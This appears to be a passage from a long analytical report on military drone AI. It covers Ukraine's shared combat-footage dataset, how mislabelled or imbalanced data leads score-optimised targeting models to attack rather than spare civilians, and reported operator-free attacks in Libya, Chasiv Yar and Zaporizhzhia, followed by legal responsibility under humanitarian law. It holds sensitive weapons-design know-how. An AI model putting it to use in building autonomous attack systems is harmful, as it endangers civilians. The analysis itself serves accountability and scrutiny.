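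Ukraine cannot close this library by withdrawing access unless Enabled Intelligence's supplier set conditions. The crews who shot the video may not know their footage is in it. An American court could order a Virginia company to produce its training data, though the government might object on grounds of secrecy. The court would be unlikely to obtain anything from a ministry in Kyiv.

### What a labelled frame teaches

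An annotated frame, a picture in which somebody has marked and named an object, teaches software only to recognise objects. Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka, a Ukrainian volunteer group that develops drone technology, told CEPA that a company building a Shahed interceptor needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds from different angles, not pictures of tanks or trenches. (The Shahed is an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia sends against Ukraine in large numbers.) Recent pictures matter too, because Russian crews weld cages and improvised armour onto their tanks, and software trained on older images may no longer recognise them.

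Accurate labels matter more than the amount of video. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, a developer for Ukraine's National Guard says labelling and cleaning data, along with training, are the slowest and most expensive parts of the work. He considers good labels far more important than a good model. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems has trained on millions of videos, places more importance on quantity. But more data does not correct a consistent labelling error. If labellers regularly mark tractors under camouflage nets as military trucks, another million frames labelled the same way will only increase the software's confidence in the wrong classification.

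The ministry says software trained on this dataset detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. DroneXL points out that nobody outside the system has audited the figure. A crew also needs to know how often the software marks something that isn't a target, which the detection rate doesn't measure. Suppose 1,000 Russian vehicles pass in front of the cameras and the software marks 700 of them. If it also marks 300 tractors, rocks and wrecks, 30% of its marks are wrong. If it marks 2,100 such objects, 75% are wrong. The detection rate is 70% in both cases, but a farmer on a tractor is more likely to be marked as a target in the second.

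The ministry says its frames include tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets, but it doesn't mention civilians. If the labellers had no label for civilians, a model trained on the frames has no correct category for a man carrying a spade on his shoulder. It can only classify him as infantry or ignore him, and at 400 metres on a thermal camera he may look very much like a soldier with a rifle.

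A model trained only to recognize targets can still be used in attacks without an operator. The ministry describes two common uses for models trained on its data. In one, called terminal guidance, an operator picks a target and the drone corrects its own course at the end. In the other, the machine enters a designated area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic", which presumably means rules that somebody wrote beforehand. Even if such a system had learned only what a tank looks like, it would be an autonomous weapon under both the American and Red Cross definitions if its rules called for an attack. Myronenko told UNITED24 Media that the software recommends an attack and the operator decides. That fits the first use, but it is hard to see what the operator would decide in the second.

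### Ten thousand interceptions

SkyFall, a Ukrainian manufacturer, has trained its software on recordings of pilots at work from start to finish. Its P1-SUN, a small interceptor drone that chases Shaheds, costs Ukrainian units about $1,000. DroneXL, drawing on a New York Times report, describes a demonstration in a pine forest. The software spotted a replica Shahed long before the pilot could have and marked it with a green square on the screen. The pilot flew towards it until the shape was clear, told the system to follow it and let go of the sticks. The interceptor then steered itself, and the pilot finally pressed a button for the strike.

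The company trained this system on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions because it could never have flown enough decoys to train it. By June 2026, the company had counted dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November 2025, out of thousands of interceptions.

Behaviour cloning needs the pilot's commands as well as the picture, and SkyFall may well have had some of those commands. But the software it has described detects and tracks a Shahed. Once the software has located the Shahed in the picture, ordinary guidance can steer the drone towards it, as with the car and the truck in terminal guidance. There is no public evidence that the P1-SUN copies how its pilots steered.

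Footage can also help software steer by showing how the people under attack move, rather than what the pilot does. Combat videos show drivers swerving and soldiers jumping aside at the last moment, and UNITED24 Media lists these evasive moves among the material the ministry's archive offers developers. Software that has learned how a driver swerves can aim at where the car is about to be.

Interception is also a relatively safe task to start with, because a Shahed carries no crew and few other things over Ukraine at night look and move like one. But videos of successful interceptions probably contain few images of things an interceptor should not attack, such as crewed aircraft.

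The same demonstration then moved on to ground targets. A green minivan drove in and out of the trees while a pilot marked points near it, and the system shifted its aim onto the van. Then SkyFall employees walked around the clearing pretending to be Russian soldiers. The drone's software found one of them and waited for the pilot to order a strike or call it off. It had correctly detected a person, but cameras cannot yet reliably tell a friend from an enemy. SkyFall and Ukrainian commanders stress that a human confirms each attack. They say this is now an ethical choice, because the software could attack without confirmation.

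### Retraining in the field

Kronshtadt, the maker of Russia's Orion drone, developed Mushtra-E with a state aviation institute to keep the neural networks on military drones up to date. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a unit feeds in images from its own drones, and the system checks them, retrains the recognition model and sends the new version back to the aircraft. Mushtra-E therefore looks at first like a system that learns from its operators. One version is meant for permanent airbases, another for units in the field and a third for air force headquarters, and all three can be linked. Users never have to hand over their imagery, as with the Ukrainian platform.

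CSIS's reporting on Mushtra-E covers only recognition, and nothing public suggests that it learns to steer or choose targets. It is also unclear how much Mushtra-E is used. CSIS found that Kronshtadt often promised more than it delivered, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

Still, the idea brings back Matthias's worry about machines that go on learning after their makers release them. If each airbase retrains its own model, a drone that makes a mistake in October may carry a different model from the one engineers tested in May, and drones at another base may carry a third. An investigator would need a copy of every version and the images used to train it. A unit that retrains on its own footage also decides what counts as a correct label, often in a hurry and without outside review.

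Public evidence about Russia's Lancet drone is just as one-sided. CSIS reports that the drone's maker, ZALA Aero, appears to have retrained its networks on larger and better datasets to aim for weak points on particular vehicles. One operator said he can switch on a feature called "Ira" that "takes over and does the job" on the final approach. His description sounds like terminal guidance with good target recognition, but it doesn't show that anyone recorded the operator's own final approaches and trained a network to repeat them.

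### Has anyone trained on the controls?

The clearest claim of this kind comes from the American company Scout AI, which says that Fury, its software for military robots, takes "controls learned from real-world imitation data or in simulated environments". Fury uses a vision-language-action model, which receives video and a written or spoken instruction and produces actions for a robot to carry out. Flaherty explains in *Swarm control* that engineers build such a model by taking one that already connects pictures and text, then training it further on instructions matched in time with a robot's camera footage and telemetry. If a person was controlling the robot during the recording, this is imitation learning.

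In its brief claim, the company doesn't identify the demonstrators or say how much of the training came from people and how much from simulation. The claim would be true even if the system had only learned to drive a supply vehicle down a track from a person's example. It is therefore evidence of learned steering in a military product, but not of a weapon that copies how soldiers attack.

In its best-known demonstration, Scout AI ran a ground vehicle and several drones from a single plain-language instruction, with a person supervising throughout. The software drew up a plan and submitted it for approval. It then assigned tasks to each vehicle and changed them when one of the drones found the target vehicle. It sent these orders to the vehicles' existing control software, which did the flying and driving.

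During field tests, the company's engineers record spoken comments, transcribe them and align them with the video and telemetry. This practice matters more for accountability than the demonstration does. If a tester says "stopping, there's someone behind the wall", the recording contains the reason for the maneuver as well as the maneuver itself. An army could do this with its own crews to record their reasons, which ordinary combat footage lacks. But crews who knew that lawyers might listen would probably choose their words carefully, as the Predator crew over Uruzgan did.

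None of this rules out a secret programme. A pilot's commands start at a controller on the ground, so an army can record them even when the drone is destroyed. Ukraine describes its archive as images, video and sensor data, and there is no public evidence that it includes stick movements. There is also no public evidence that Avengers Labs, the P1-SUN, Mushtra-E or Fury uses a model that learned from soldiers which people to attack and which to spare. China and Israel are harder to judge. Both have large drone industries and strong reasons not to reveal what they train on, so outsiders can infer little from the lack of public evidence. Eschmann and Loianno observed in *HyperDrone* that imitation of human pilots never became common in drone research. This is only weak evidence about military work, but military engineers can use the same simulators and may also have decided against imitation.

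### A model that always attacks

Suppose engineers have an archive of 10,000 recordings, of which 9,700 end in an attack and 300 in a break-off, and use it to train a model to select targets. They train the model to predict what the crew did, and measure how often it is right. A model that always attacks, whatever the camera shows, would match 97% of the crews' decisions despite having learned nothing about when to break off.

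A higher score need not mean more restraint. Let 180 of the 300 crews have broken off because of a weak battery or a failing video link, and the other 120 because a civilian was nearby. These three models might come out of the training:

| What the model does | Recorded decisions it matches | Civilians' cases in which it breaks off |
|---|---|---|
| Always attacks | 9,700 (97%) | 0 of 120 |
| Breaks off only for technical faults | 9,880 (98.8%) | 0 of 120 |
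| Breaks off in all 300 cases, and also in 500 where the crew attacked | 9,500 (95%) | 120 of 120 |

The model with the best score detects a weak battery and attacks with civilians nearby, while the only model that ever spares anyone has the lowest score. An engineer who chooses by score would therefore pick the model that attacks.

Better image recognition doesn't fix this. Suppose a cyclist is visible in 160 of the recordings, and the crew broke off in 60 and attacked in the other 100. In most of those 100, the cyclist may have been far enough away to be safe, or the crew may not have noticed him or cared. A model can recognise every cyclist and still attack each time, because crews attacked more often than not.

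The standard remedy is to give the rare cases more weight. If each break-off for a civilian counts ten times, the cyclist's cases stand at 600 to 100 in favour of breaking off, and the model breaks off. A weight of ten means that attacking when the crew held back is ten times as bad as losing a target. No recording contains that judgement, so somebody has to make it and ought to sign for it. Weighting also adds no new examples, so the model still has only 120 situations from which to learn what a civilian in danger looks like, and the next one may resemble none of them.

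A real archive would probably be worse than this one, because crews have little reason to save video of attacks they called off. Macaulay reports that Ukrainian drones recorded around 820,000 verified strikes in 2025, but Ukraine apparently publishes no count of called-off attacks. If the crews in the example had actually called off 2,000 attacks and kept 300 of the recordings, called-off attacks would have made up 17% of their decisions but only 3% of the model's training data.

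Even the recordings that exist leave out the pilots' reasons for attacking. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the ministry's AI centre, told UNITED24 Media that military AI must be explainable, so that a system can justify the action it proposes. That would help an operator who has time to read the justification. But a model trained on these recordings can't provide the pilots' reasons. At best, it can identify which part of the image was decisive.

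Later findings are also missing. A strike counts as verified when somebody confirms the hit, even if nobody has confirmed who was hit. On the evening of the Kabul strike in 2021, an archive would have stored Zemari Ahmadi's white Corolla as a correctly attacked car bomb, and the Pentagon took more than two weeks to admit that it was not one. Somebody then has to correct the label and tell any company that has trained a model on it in the meantime.

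### Why share the footage at all?

Ukraine argues first that it needs to share the recordings to survive. Russia has more shells, missiles and aircraft, and is training its own software. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said when he announced the scheme in March that Ukraine must outperform Russia "in every technological cycle". A country under invasion can't be expected to wait until philosophers agree on responsibility gaps. Pilots are also scarce, and SkyFall's head of autonomy told reporters that his company is limited more by training enough pilots than by building interceptors.

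Sharing also speeds up the work. The ministry thinks that private companies could hardly build a dataset of this size and quality themselves, and it hopes to get new systems for the front in return for opening its own. But Brian Streem, who runs the drone company Vermeer, told Euromaidan Press that a team of engineers who received this "magical data" with no particular problem to solve wouldn't know what to do with it. Developers there repeatedly said that the value of data depends on the task. Detecting a Shahed from far away is a different job from following a quadcopter at 200 metres, and a model learns different things from thermal images taken at night than from daylight ones.

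For civilians, the best argument for sharing the recordings is that they should improve recognition. A model trained on real smoke, snow and wreckage should make fewer mistakes than one trained on clean pictures from a test range, which is an important gain if armies are going to use such software anyway. DroneXL argues that the data belongs with accountable militaries that have rules of engagement. CEPA argues that the unsettled ethical questions call for firm rules while the technology is coming into service, not an end to sharing. Both arguments depend on someone writing the rules and labelling the data with civilians in mind. More pictures of tanks will make software better at finding tanks, but may do very little to protect a civilian carrying a spade.

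Lack of consent is probably the weakest objection to sharing footage when it is used to train an army to recognise tanks. Armies have always studied pictures of the enemy without asking permission, and a soldier who films under orders expects his army to use the film. Commercial use would be harder to defend. Some of these videos show men in the last seconds of their lives, and Kant named item delivery as a likely commercial use for drones trained on his company's collection. A Ukrainian pilot might well be glad for his recordings to help defend Kharkiv but object to their use for delivery drones. At the least, an army could tell its crews who trains on their recordings and let them ask for some to be left out.

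Unlawful attacks in the data are a more serious problem, and how serious depends on the task. The video of the second strike on the wounded soldier near Kupiansk could badly mislead a model that learns whom to attack, but a frame with his outline marked "infantry" may be a correct example for a model that learns to recognize soldiers. Even recognition data should preferably have a separate label for people who are wounded or surrendering, since the law protects them and a model that can't distinguish them from other soldiers will mark them as targets. Someone would have to review the archive for such cases. A foreign company that can't take the footage away is badly placed to do this, so the work falls to the ministry, whose own forces carried out the strikes. Courts may have to decide whether a supplier of bad examples is liable for what a drone trained on them does.

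The hardest objection to answer is that Ukraine loses control over how others later use its data. The first trial under its agreement with Britain turns buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that will guard a British defence site from "protestors and hostile actors", according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. The government adds that airports, prisons and railways could also use the technology. The sensor is not a weapon, and guarding a base is ordinary. But Ukrainian crews recorded their war to stop an invasion, and within months of the archive opening, a foreign government was preparing to use Ukrainian data to watch for its own protesters. Britain is also considering using the data to identify targets, a defence source told Rozouvan (2026) in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*.

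The ministry has some leverage over companies that need up-to-date pictures because it can refuse their next request, but it can't recall a model that is already outside its control. This may not matter for long with tanks, because armour and camouflage change within months and an old model gets steadily worse at finding them. A model trained to find people on a thermal camera will stay useful for much longer to anyone who obtains it.

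## Reported attacks without an operator, 2020 to 2026

Software that can only recognise tanks or people becomes part of an autonomous weapon when someone adds a rule to attack whatever it recognises. Since 2021, United Nations investigators, a Ukrainian drone maker, a Washington think tank and Ukrainian officials have each described attacks in which a weapon apparently picked its own target without an operator. The evidence varies widely. For Libya it is a few lines in a very long document, while in Zaporizhzhia investigators recovered a drone's computer and say they could read its code.

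### Libya, 2020

In March 2020 the government in Tripoli, with Turkish weapons and advisers, began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in eastern Libya. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers were then hunted down by large armed drones "or" by lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. It added that the users had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

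Those words describe what the weapon could do. A drone that can attack without a data link can usually attack with one too, and the Panel's phrase for the attacks, "remotely engaged", is consistent with an operator at the controls. The passage gives no date, place or victim for any attack by a Kargu-2. The Panel was more definite about the drones' presence in Libya, as it identified the delivery on 27 May 2020 and held Turkey responsible.

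It is just as unclear whether a Kargu-2 killed anyone. The Panel's phrase "significant casualties" follows a sentence about Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems and most naturally refers to them. An article from The Verge, which the ICRC reprints in its online casebook, took the phrase to mean that the drones caused significant casualties among Haftar's forces. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), published at the American military academy at West Point, noted that the Panel did not say for certain that the drones had killed people.

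The Panel was badly placed to find out whether the drone had flown without an operator. *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, published by the French military site Theatrum Belli, points out that war and the pandemic kept the Panel's members away from most of the sites, so they relied heavily on testimony and social media. A photograph of wreckage can identify the drone, but to show that it flew without an operator, the Panel would have needed something like a recording of the radio traffic at the time or the drone's own log.

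The manufacturer, STM, denied the story. Its chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack until the drone strikes, according to The EurAsian Times. He had an interest in denying it, and his description of how the drone normally works doesn't establish how Tripoli's forces used it. The Kargu-2 was probably in the fighting and may have attacked on its own, but nobody has shown publicly that it did.

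The Panel also lists a Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks any radar it detects, among the deliveries to Tripoli's forces. If they launched it, they used a weapon designed to select its own targets.

### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist about a mid-2024 test in which he says he took part. Ten quadcopters flew to the front line in what he called "Terminator mode". The drones reportedly cut their communications link, used onboard software to search the area, and attacked what they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) says the Ukrainian embassy hosted the press event where he spoke. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut.

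AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Nobody could watch, because the drones sent back no video. Piloted drones checked the area afterwards, according to Tom's Hardware. The drones' maker said that everything in the area would be dead, but the reported toll from ten drones was two soldiers and one truck, which suggests that several of them found nothing or missed.

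If the account is accurate, the machines did all three of the operator's tasks, which were recognising targets, steering and selecting what to attack. The only human decision about targets was the choice of an area and a time. "Everything it sees" means only what engineers have trained the software to detect. A soldier it fails to detect survives, while one who raises his hands may still be classified as a person and therefore as a target. Kokhanovskyy mentions no rule for sparing anyone.

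The evidence consists almost entirely of his own statement, which the Ukrainian government has not confirmed. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) called it the most concrete confirmation yet that a machine had killed a human by its own decision, but he manufactured the machine, so his confirmation is not independent. He also thinks Ukraine should relax its rules on autonomous targeting, and he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that need a person only for the last step. On the other hand, he was describing a possible breach of his own country's policy, which he seems unlikely to have invented. He said that his company had not repeated the test.

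Nobody has released any logs, wreckage or names. It is unclear which commander approved the flight, how anyone checked that no Ukrainian soldiers or civilians were in the area, and what the drones that found no target did next.

### A Russian drone without a modem

Ukrainian specialists have taken apart several V2Us, small Russian attack drones with a warhead of up to three kilograms and a range of about 40 to 60 kilometres. Based on their findings, CSIS judges that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

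V2U drones that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 contained a modem for mobile phone networks, through which an operator could have sent commands. Those they intercepted in October and November had no modem or any other means of communication, so nobody could have steered them or called them off after launch. These later drones carried a laser altimeter for flying low without satellite navigation and a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia makes for robots and similar machines.

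A missing modem does not prove that the drone picks its own target, because a drone with no radio could also fly to stored coordinates and explode there. The Nvidia computer does not prove it either, because Russia has put the same model in other weapons. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* quotes an analyst who described the module in both the Shahed and the V2U as a kind of self-guiding warhead for the last stretch of the flight.

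The V2U drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely used network that finds objects in pictures. CSIS writes that the drone recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". That is hard to reconcile with YOLOv5, which normally attaches a label such as "truck" to each object it finds. The difference matters to an investigator because software can apply a rule about buses only if it distinguishes them from trucks, rather than heading for anything large and moving.

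CSIS also relies on how the drones behaved. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. This is not strong evidence that the drones selected the target themselves, because the drones recovered over the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have sent the seven towards the vehicles. Saying that they left their planned route also requires knowing that route, and a witness on the ground sees only the flight path.

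The V2Us seem to fly in groups of six or seven and may recognise one another by markings on their wings, which would let them coordinate without radio. CSIS presents this as an inference. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes coordination across dozens of drones, well beyond what CSIS reports.

The evidence that the later V2Us attacked without an operator is good but incomplete. They flew without one and carried software that could find targets, but no public source provides a well-documented attack, with a known target and result, by one of the drones without a modem.

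### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone resembling a model aeroplane came down near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was fleeing, and two men. The Insider names the men as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

Andrew Kramer of The New York Times reported in August 2026 that no pilot had guided the drone (*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). He cites Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city. The drone was a Molniya, a type that Russian volunteers first built in garages from foam and plywood for about $300. The ordinary version already has terminal guidance, which, according to CSIS, follows a patch of strong contrast without identifying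 the object.

The drones in Zaporizhzhia had cameras but no antennas. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026). Investigators found Jetson Orin computers in the wreckage. Ukrainian officials said that the Russians had not encrypted the computer, so the investigators could look at its contents. They found pictures of the terrain, which would let the drone follow landmarks to its destination, and code that showed which kinds of object, including propane tanks, it was trained to recognise and attack.

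Each of these findings could also come from a drone that does not select its own targets.

| What investigators reported | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A Jetson Orin computer | The drone could analyse camera images in flight | Terminal guidance onto a target that an operator has marked |
| No antenna and no radio signals | Nobody could steer the drone or call it off | A drone that flies to stored coordinates |
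| Stored pictures of the terrain | The drone navigated by landmarks | A drone that navigates this way and then hits a fixed point |
| Code listing types of target | The drone looked for those objects itself | With an antenna, a tool for helping an operator aim |

The missing antenna and the list of target types are much stronger evidence together. A drone without an antenna cannot show an operator anything, and a drone that flies to a fixed point has no use for a list of target types. The conclusion that the drone chose its aim point therefore depends mainly on the code. The code, like the terrain pictures, was stored on the computer, and only the Ukrainian side is known to have examined the computer's contents.

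Reporters saw debris from two other drones that had failed to explode, and they photographed the computers inside. Nvidia confirmed the model. The company said it does not sell the product in Russia but that resellers offer it widely. Meduza noted that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Nvidia's confirmation supports what the officials said about the hardware but not what they said about the software, and it does not show that the fatal drone was built like the other two.

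Ukraine is at war with Russia and has reasons to stress both the danger of Russian drones and the American parts inside them. Still, the officials' account fits other evidence. Ukrainian investigators had found drones with a camera and a computer but no antenna before 6 July, and Ukraine dates the Russian tests in the city to May. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), Meduza and The Insider all retold the Times report, so they do not independently confirm it.

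Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Times that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with a self-targeting system killing civilians. A few months earlier, CSIS had written that Russia kept developing the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Both statements can be true if those casualties were injuries, or if nobody had documented the deaths well enough.

When a person flies a drone by radio, the attacker receives the recording and can keep it secret. In this strike, no video reached the Russian side, and any record of the final approach was only on board. The victims' country recovered the drone's computer and could read it because the Russians had not encrypted it. Investigators cannot count on recovering a readable computer after another strike.

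### What people chose and what the machine chose

People chose Zaporizhzhia and the particular petrol station for this attack, loaded the pictures that would guide the drone there, and decided that it should recognise propane tanks. Local air-defence officials say Russia has aimed these drones at petrol station pumps and tanks and at military recruitment centres, but they do not know why it chose those targets for the tests.

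The drone's software picked the exact point to hit, most likely the tanks, only once the drone was near the petrol station. It did not select the station itself as a target and, as far as anyone knows, did not select the three people. The drone never reached the point its software had picked. According to The Insider, it failed to get round a building beside the station. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) puts the choice and the deaths side by side, so a reader could easily mistake the first for the cause of the second.

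The immediate cause of the deaths was thus a steering failure. A drone without recognition software, flying to stored coordinates at the same station, might have hit the same wall. A pilot with a live picture might have avoided the building, or seen Bubynets running and turned away, although pilots in this war have also struck civilians they could see. If the drone had worked as intended, it would have blown up propane tanks at a petrol station, which could have killed more people. However a court might judge each person's liability, the most dangerous decision was to send an explosive drone there at all.

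Whether this was an autonomous weapon depends on which official definition is used. Under the American directive, someone could argue that it was semi-autonomous because the operators had selected the station and left the software only to refine the aim. Under the ICRC's definition, the drone was probably autonomous, at least within the grounds of the petrol station. "Propane tank" is a target profile under that definition, and whoever launched the drone could not know which tank it would head for, or whether it would pick something else that looked like one.

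Some experts told the Times that armies should be required to put AI in their weapons, because a weapon that checks its target before striking is safer than an unguided shell. This argument holds only if the weapon also checks for people and has a rule for aborting the attack. The officials described code that listed things to attack, but nothing they reported suggests that the drone could recognise a bystander or would have acted differently if it had.

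### What the drones in wide use can do

Attacks like the one in Zaporizhzhia were still rare in late 2026. The great majority of drones with AI still had only terminal guidance. Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, by CSIS's count, and all the mass-produced versions had only the simple tracker.

Ukraine's best-known example is the Hornet, a fixed-wing drone from Swift Beat, the company of former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Axe describes how Hornets and similar drones began striking Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front in the spring of 2026. He calls them autonomous, but the function he describes is terminal guidance. It is harder for the operator to judge whether a vehicle is military when it is far from the front, because a vehicle in the trenches almost certainly is, while a van on a road 100 miles further back may belong to a civilian.

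Another Swift Beat drone, the Bumblebee, may be more autonomous. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March that it can pick out a particular target from a database and can work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("It is no longer possible to stop the development", 2026). The Bumblebee would be an autonomous weapon only if "without a pilot" means that it finds the target itself, but the phrase could also mean that it finishes an attack after the pilot has marked a target.

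Developers told Euromaidan Press, in an article published no later than April 2026, that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. However, one of them, a mathematician who builds drones for Ukraine's National Guard, said both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. He expected that to change within 18 months. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Most of the interviewees meant a weapon that can navigate, search, identify and attack reliably in large numbers, so a few experimental drones over Zaporizhzhia do not disprove their claim.

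Reliability was the main obstacle. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that in battlefield tests the software regularly missed tanks that pilots could see. Merlin Hipp of Lancelot Systems said his model identified Russian targets with more than 80% certainty, and showed the reporter pictures of vehicles with a percentage above each one. These percentages are scores the network gives its own answers. They measure accuracy only if someone has checked that answers scored at 80% are right about 80% of the time.

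Commanders have a strong reason to keep pilots until the software rarely misses tanks, because each miss wastes a drone. They have less reason to wait until it stops mistaking tractors for tanks, because that error mostly harms the farmer. An army could therefore stop needing pilots for its own purposes well before the software is safe for anyone else.

Ukraine is also testing weapons that select their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, told the Times that its forces were trying them out in Russian-occupied Crimea, and Meduza adds that nobody has reported deaths from them. Danylo Tsvok of the defence ministry's AI centre told AP that the aim was efficiency and not "100% autonomy". The two officials' statements are in tension, but both can be true, since a ministry can test a weapon that it does not plan to rely on.

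In the same interview, AP mentions a successful attack that, according to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine carried out without any human soldiers. His claim is that no soldiers were on the ground, but people may well have controlled the machines remotely. At the end of October, NPR reported Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

Other recent wars have raised a different controversy, over strikes that people approve with the help of AI. According to Small Wars Journal, American forces in the 2026 Iran war used AI to help detect, identify and rank targets, and their concept of operations left the final decision to a person. That describes how strikes were meant to work and cannot show how carefully anyone checked a particular one. The best-known reports from Gaza also concern software that proposes targets for Israeli officers to approve. An officer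 who approves a long list too quickly may exercise little real judgement, but a person still approves the targets, which nobody did in Zaporizhzhia after launch.

### Copied operators, or recognition and rules?

None of these cases contains evidence that a weapon learned to attack by copying its operators. The accounts of the Kargu-2 and the quadcopters near Chasiv Yar do not describe how engineers trained the software. The available evidence suggests that the V2U and the Zaporizhzhia drone combined trained recognition with hand-written rules.

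YOLOv5, the V2U's reported network, takes in a picture and returns boxes, labels and scores. Other software has to supply the steering commands and the decision to attack. The Zaporizhzhia drone's reported behaviour needs only a few instructions on top of such a network: fly to a particular station, look for a tank and head for it. No pilot has to demonstrate these steps. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told the Times that the drone was "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". If he is right, its training examples came from computer-generated scenes and may have included no combat recordings.

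The seven V2Us reportedly circled before attacking in May 2025. They could have been following a programmed rule to circle until the other drones arrived. Observers on the ground could not tell this from imitation of a human pilot, who might also circle before attacking a group of vehicles.

The contents of a recovered computer could show which kind of network a drone used. A network trained by behaviour cloning would output steering commands instead of boxes and labels. Euromaidan Press describes one common design with separate models for processing video, identifying targets and working out control signals. The control model could in principle have learned from pilots or from a simulator. Ukrainian officials have described the terrain pictures and target types from the Zaporizhzhia computer, but have not mentioned a network that outputs steering commands, though the computer may have contained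 one.

A written list of targets is easier to investigate than a habit learned from recorded flights. Someone decided to include propane tanks in the code that Ukrainian officials describe. If a drone had instead learned to dive at propane tanks from thousands of recordings, it's possible that nobody decided it should.

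## Who is legally responsible when the drone chooses the target

Somebody decided that the drone in Zaporizhzhia should look for propane tanks. Whether a court could convict that person, or anyone else, over the three deaths depends mostly on what the accused knew and intended. A prosecutor who charges an individual with a war crime has to prove that the person had a guilty mind, but a state can owe reparations without such proof.

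### The rules and the crimes

The main treaty rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that binds both Russia and Ukraine. Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The rule of precautions requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians where possible, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

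*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2022 study by Bo, Bruun and Boulanin for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains that a state can be responsible for breaching any of these rules, but only serious violations are war crimes. Neglecting precautions isn't itself a war crime, though a prosecutor may use it as evidence that a commander meant to hit civilians.

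The treaties also define the crimes differently. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), a person commits a war crime by intentionally directing an attack against civilians or civilian objects, even if the attack misses. Under Additional Protocol I, an unlawful attack is a war crime only if it kills or injures someone.

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge". The accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully", which the Red Cross commentary interprets more broadly.

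| State of mind | Example | Rome Statute | Additional Protocol I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | An officer aims a drone at civilians | Enough | Enough |
| Near-certainty | The officer knows the drone will almost certainly hit them | Enough | Enough |
| Recklessness | The officer sees a serious risk to them and launches anyway | Not enough, according to many scholars | Enough, according to the Red Cross and international tribunals, though some dispute it |
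| Negligence | The officer should have seen the risk but didn't | Not enough | Not enough |

Most of the legal argument about autonomous weapons concerns recklessness, because an officer who launches one usually knows it may go wrong but hopes it won't.

Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, people are criminally responsible if they commit a crime, alone or with others, or order one. Helpers are responsible only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime or knowingly contribute to a group's plan to commit it. Article 28 adds command responsibility, which makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

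### The strike as Ukraine describes it

According to Ukraine, people chose the petrol station and the software picked only the point to hit there, so the strongest case is against whoever chose the station. The charge would be directing an attack against a civilian object. The software's role would be a poor defence, because if the station was civilian, so was every fuel tank on its grounds, and it makes no legal difference which one the drone picked. It also doesn't matter under the Rome Statute that the drone never reached the station.

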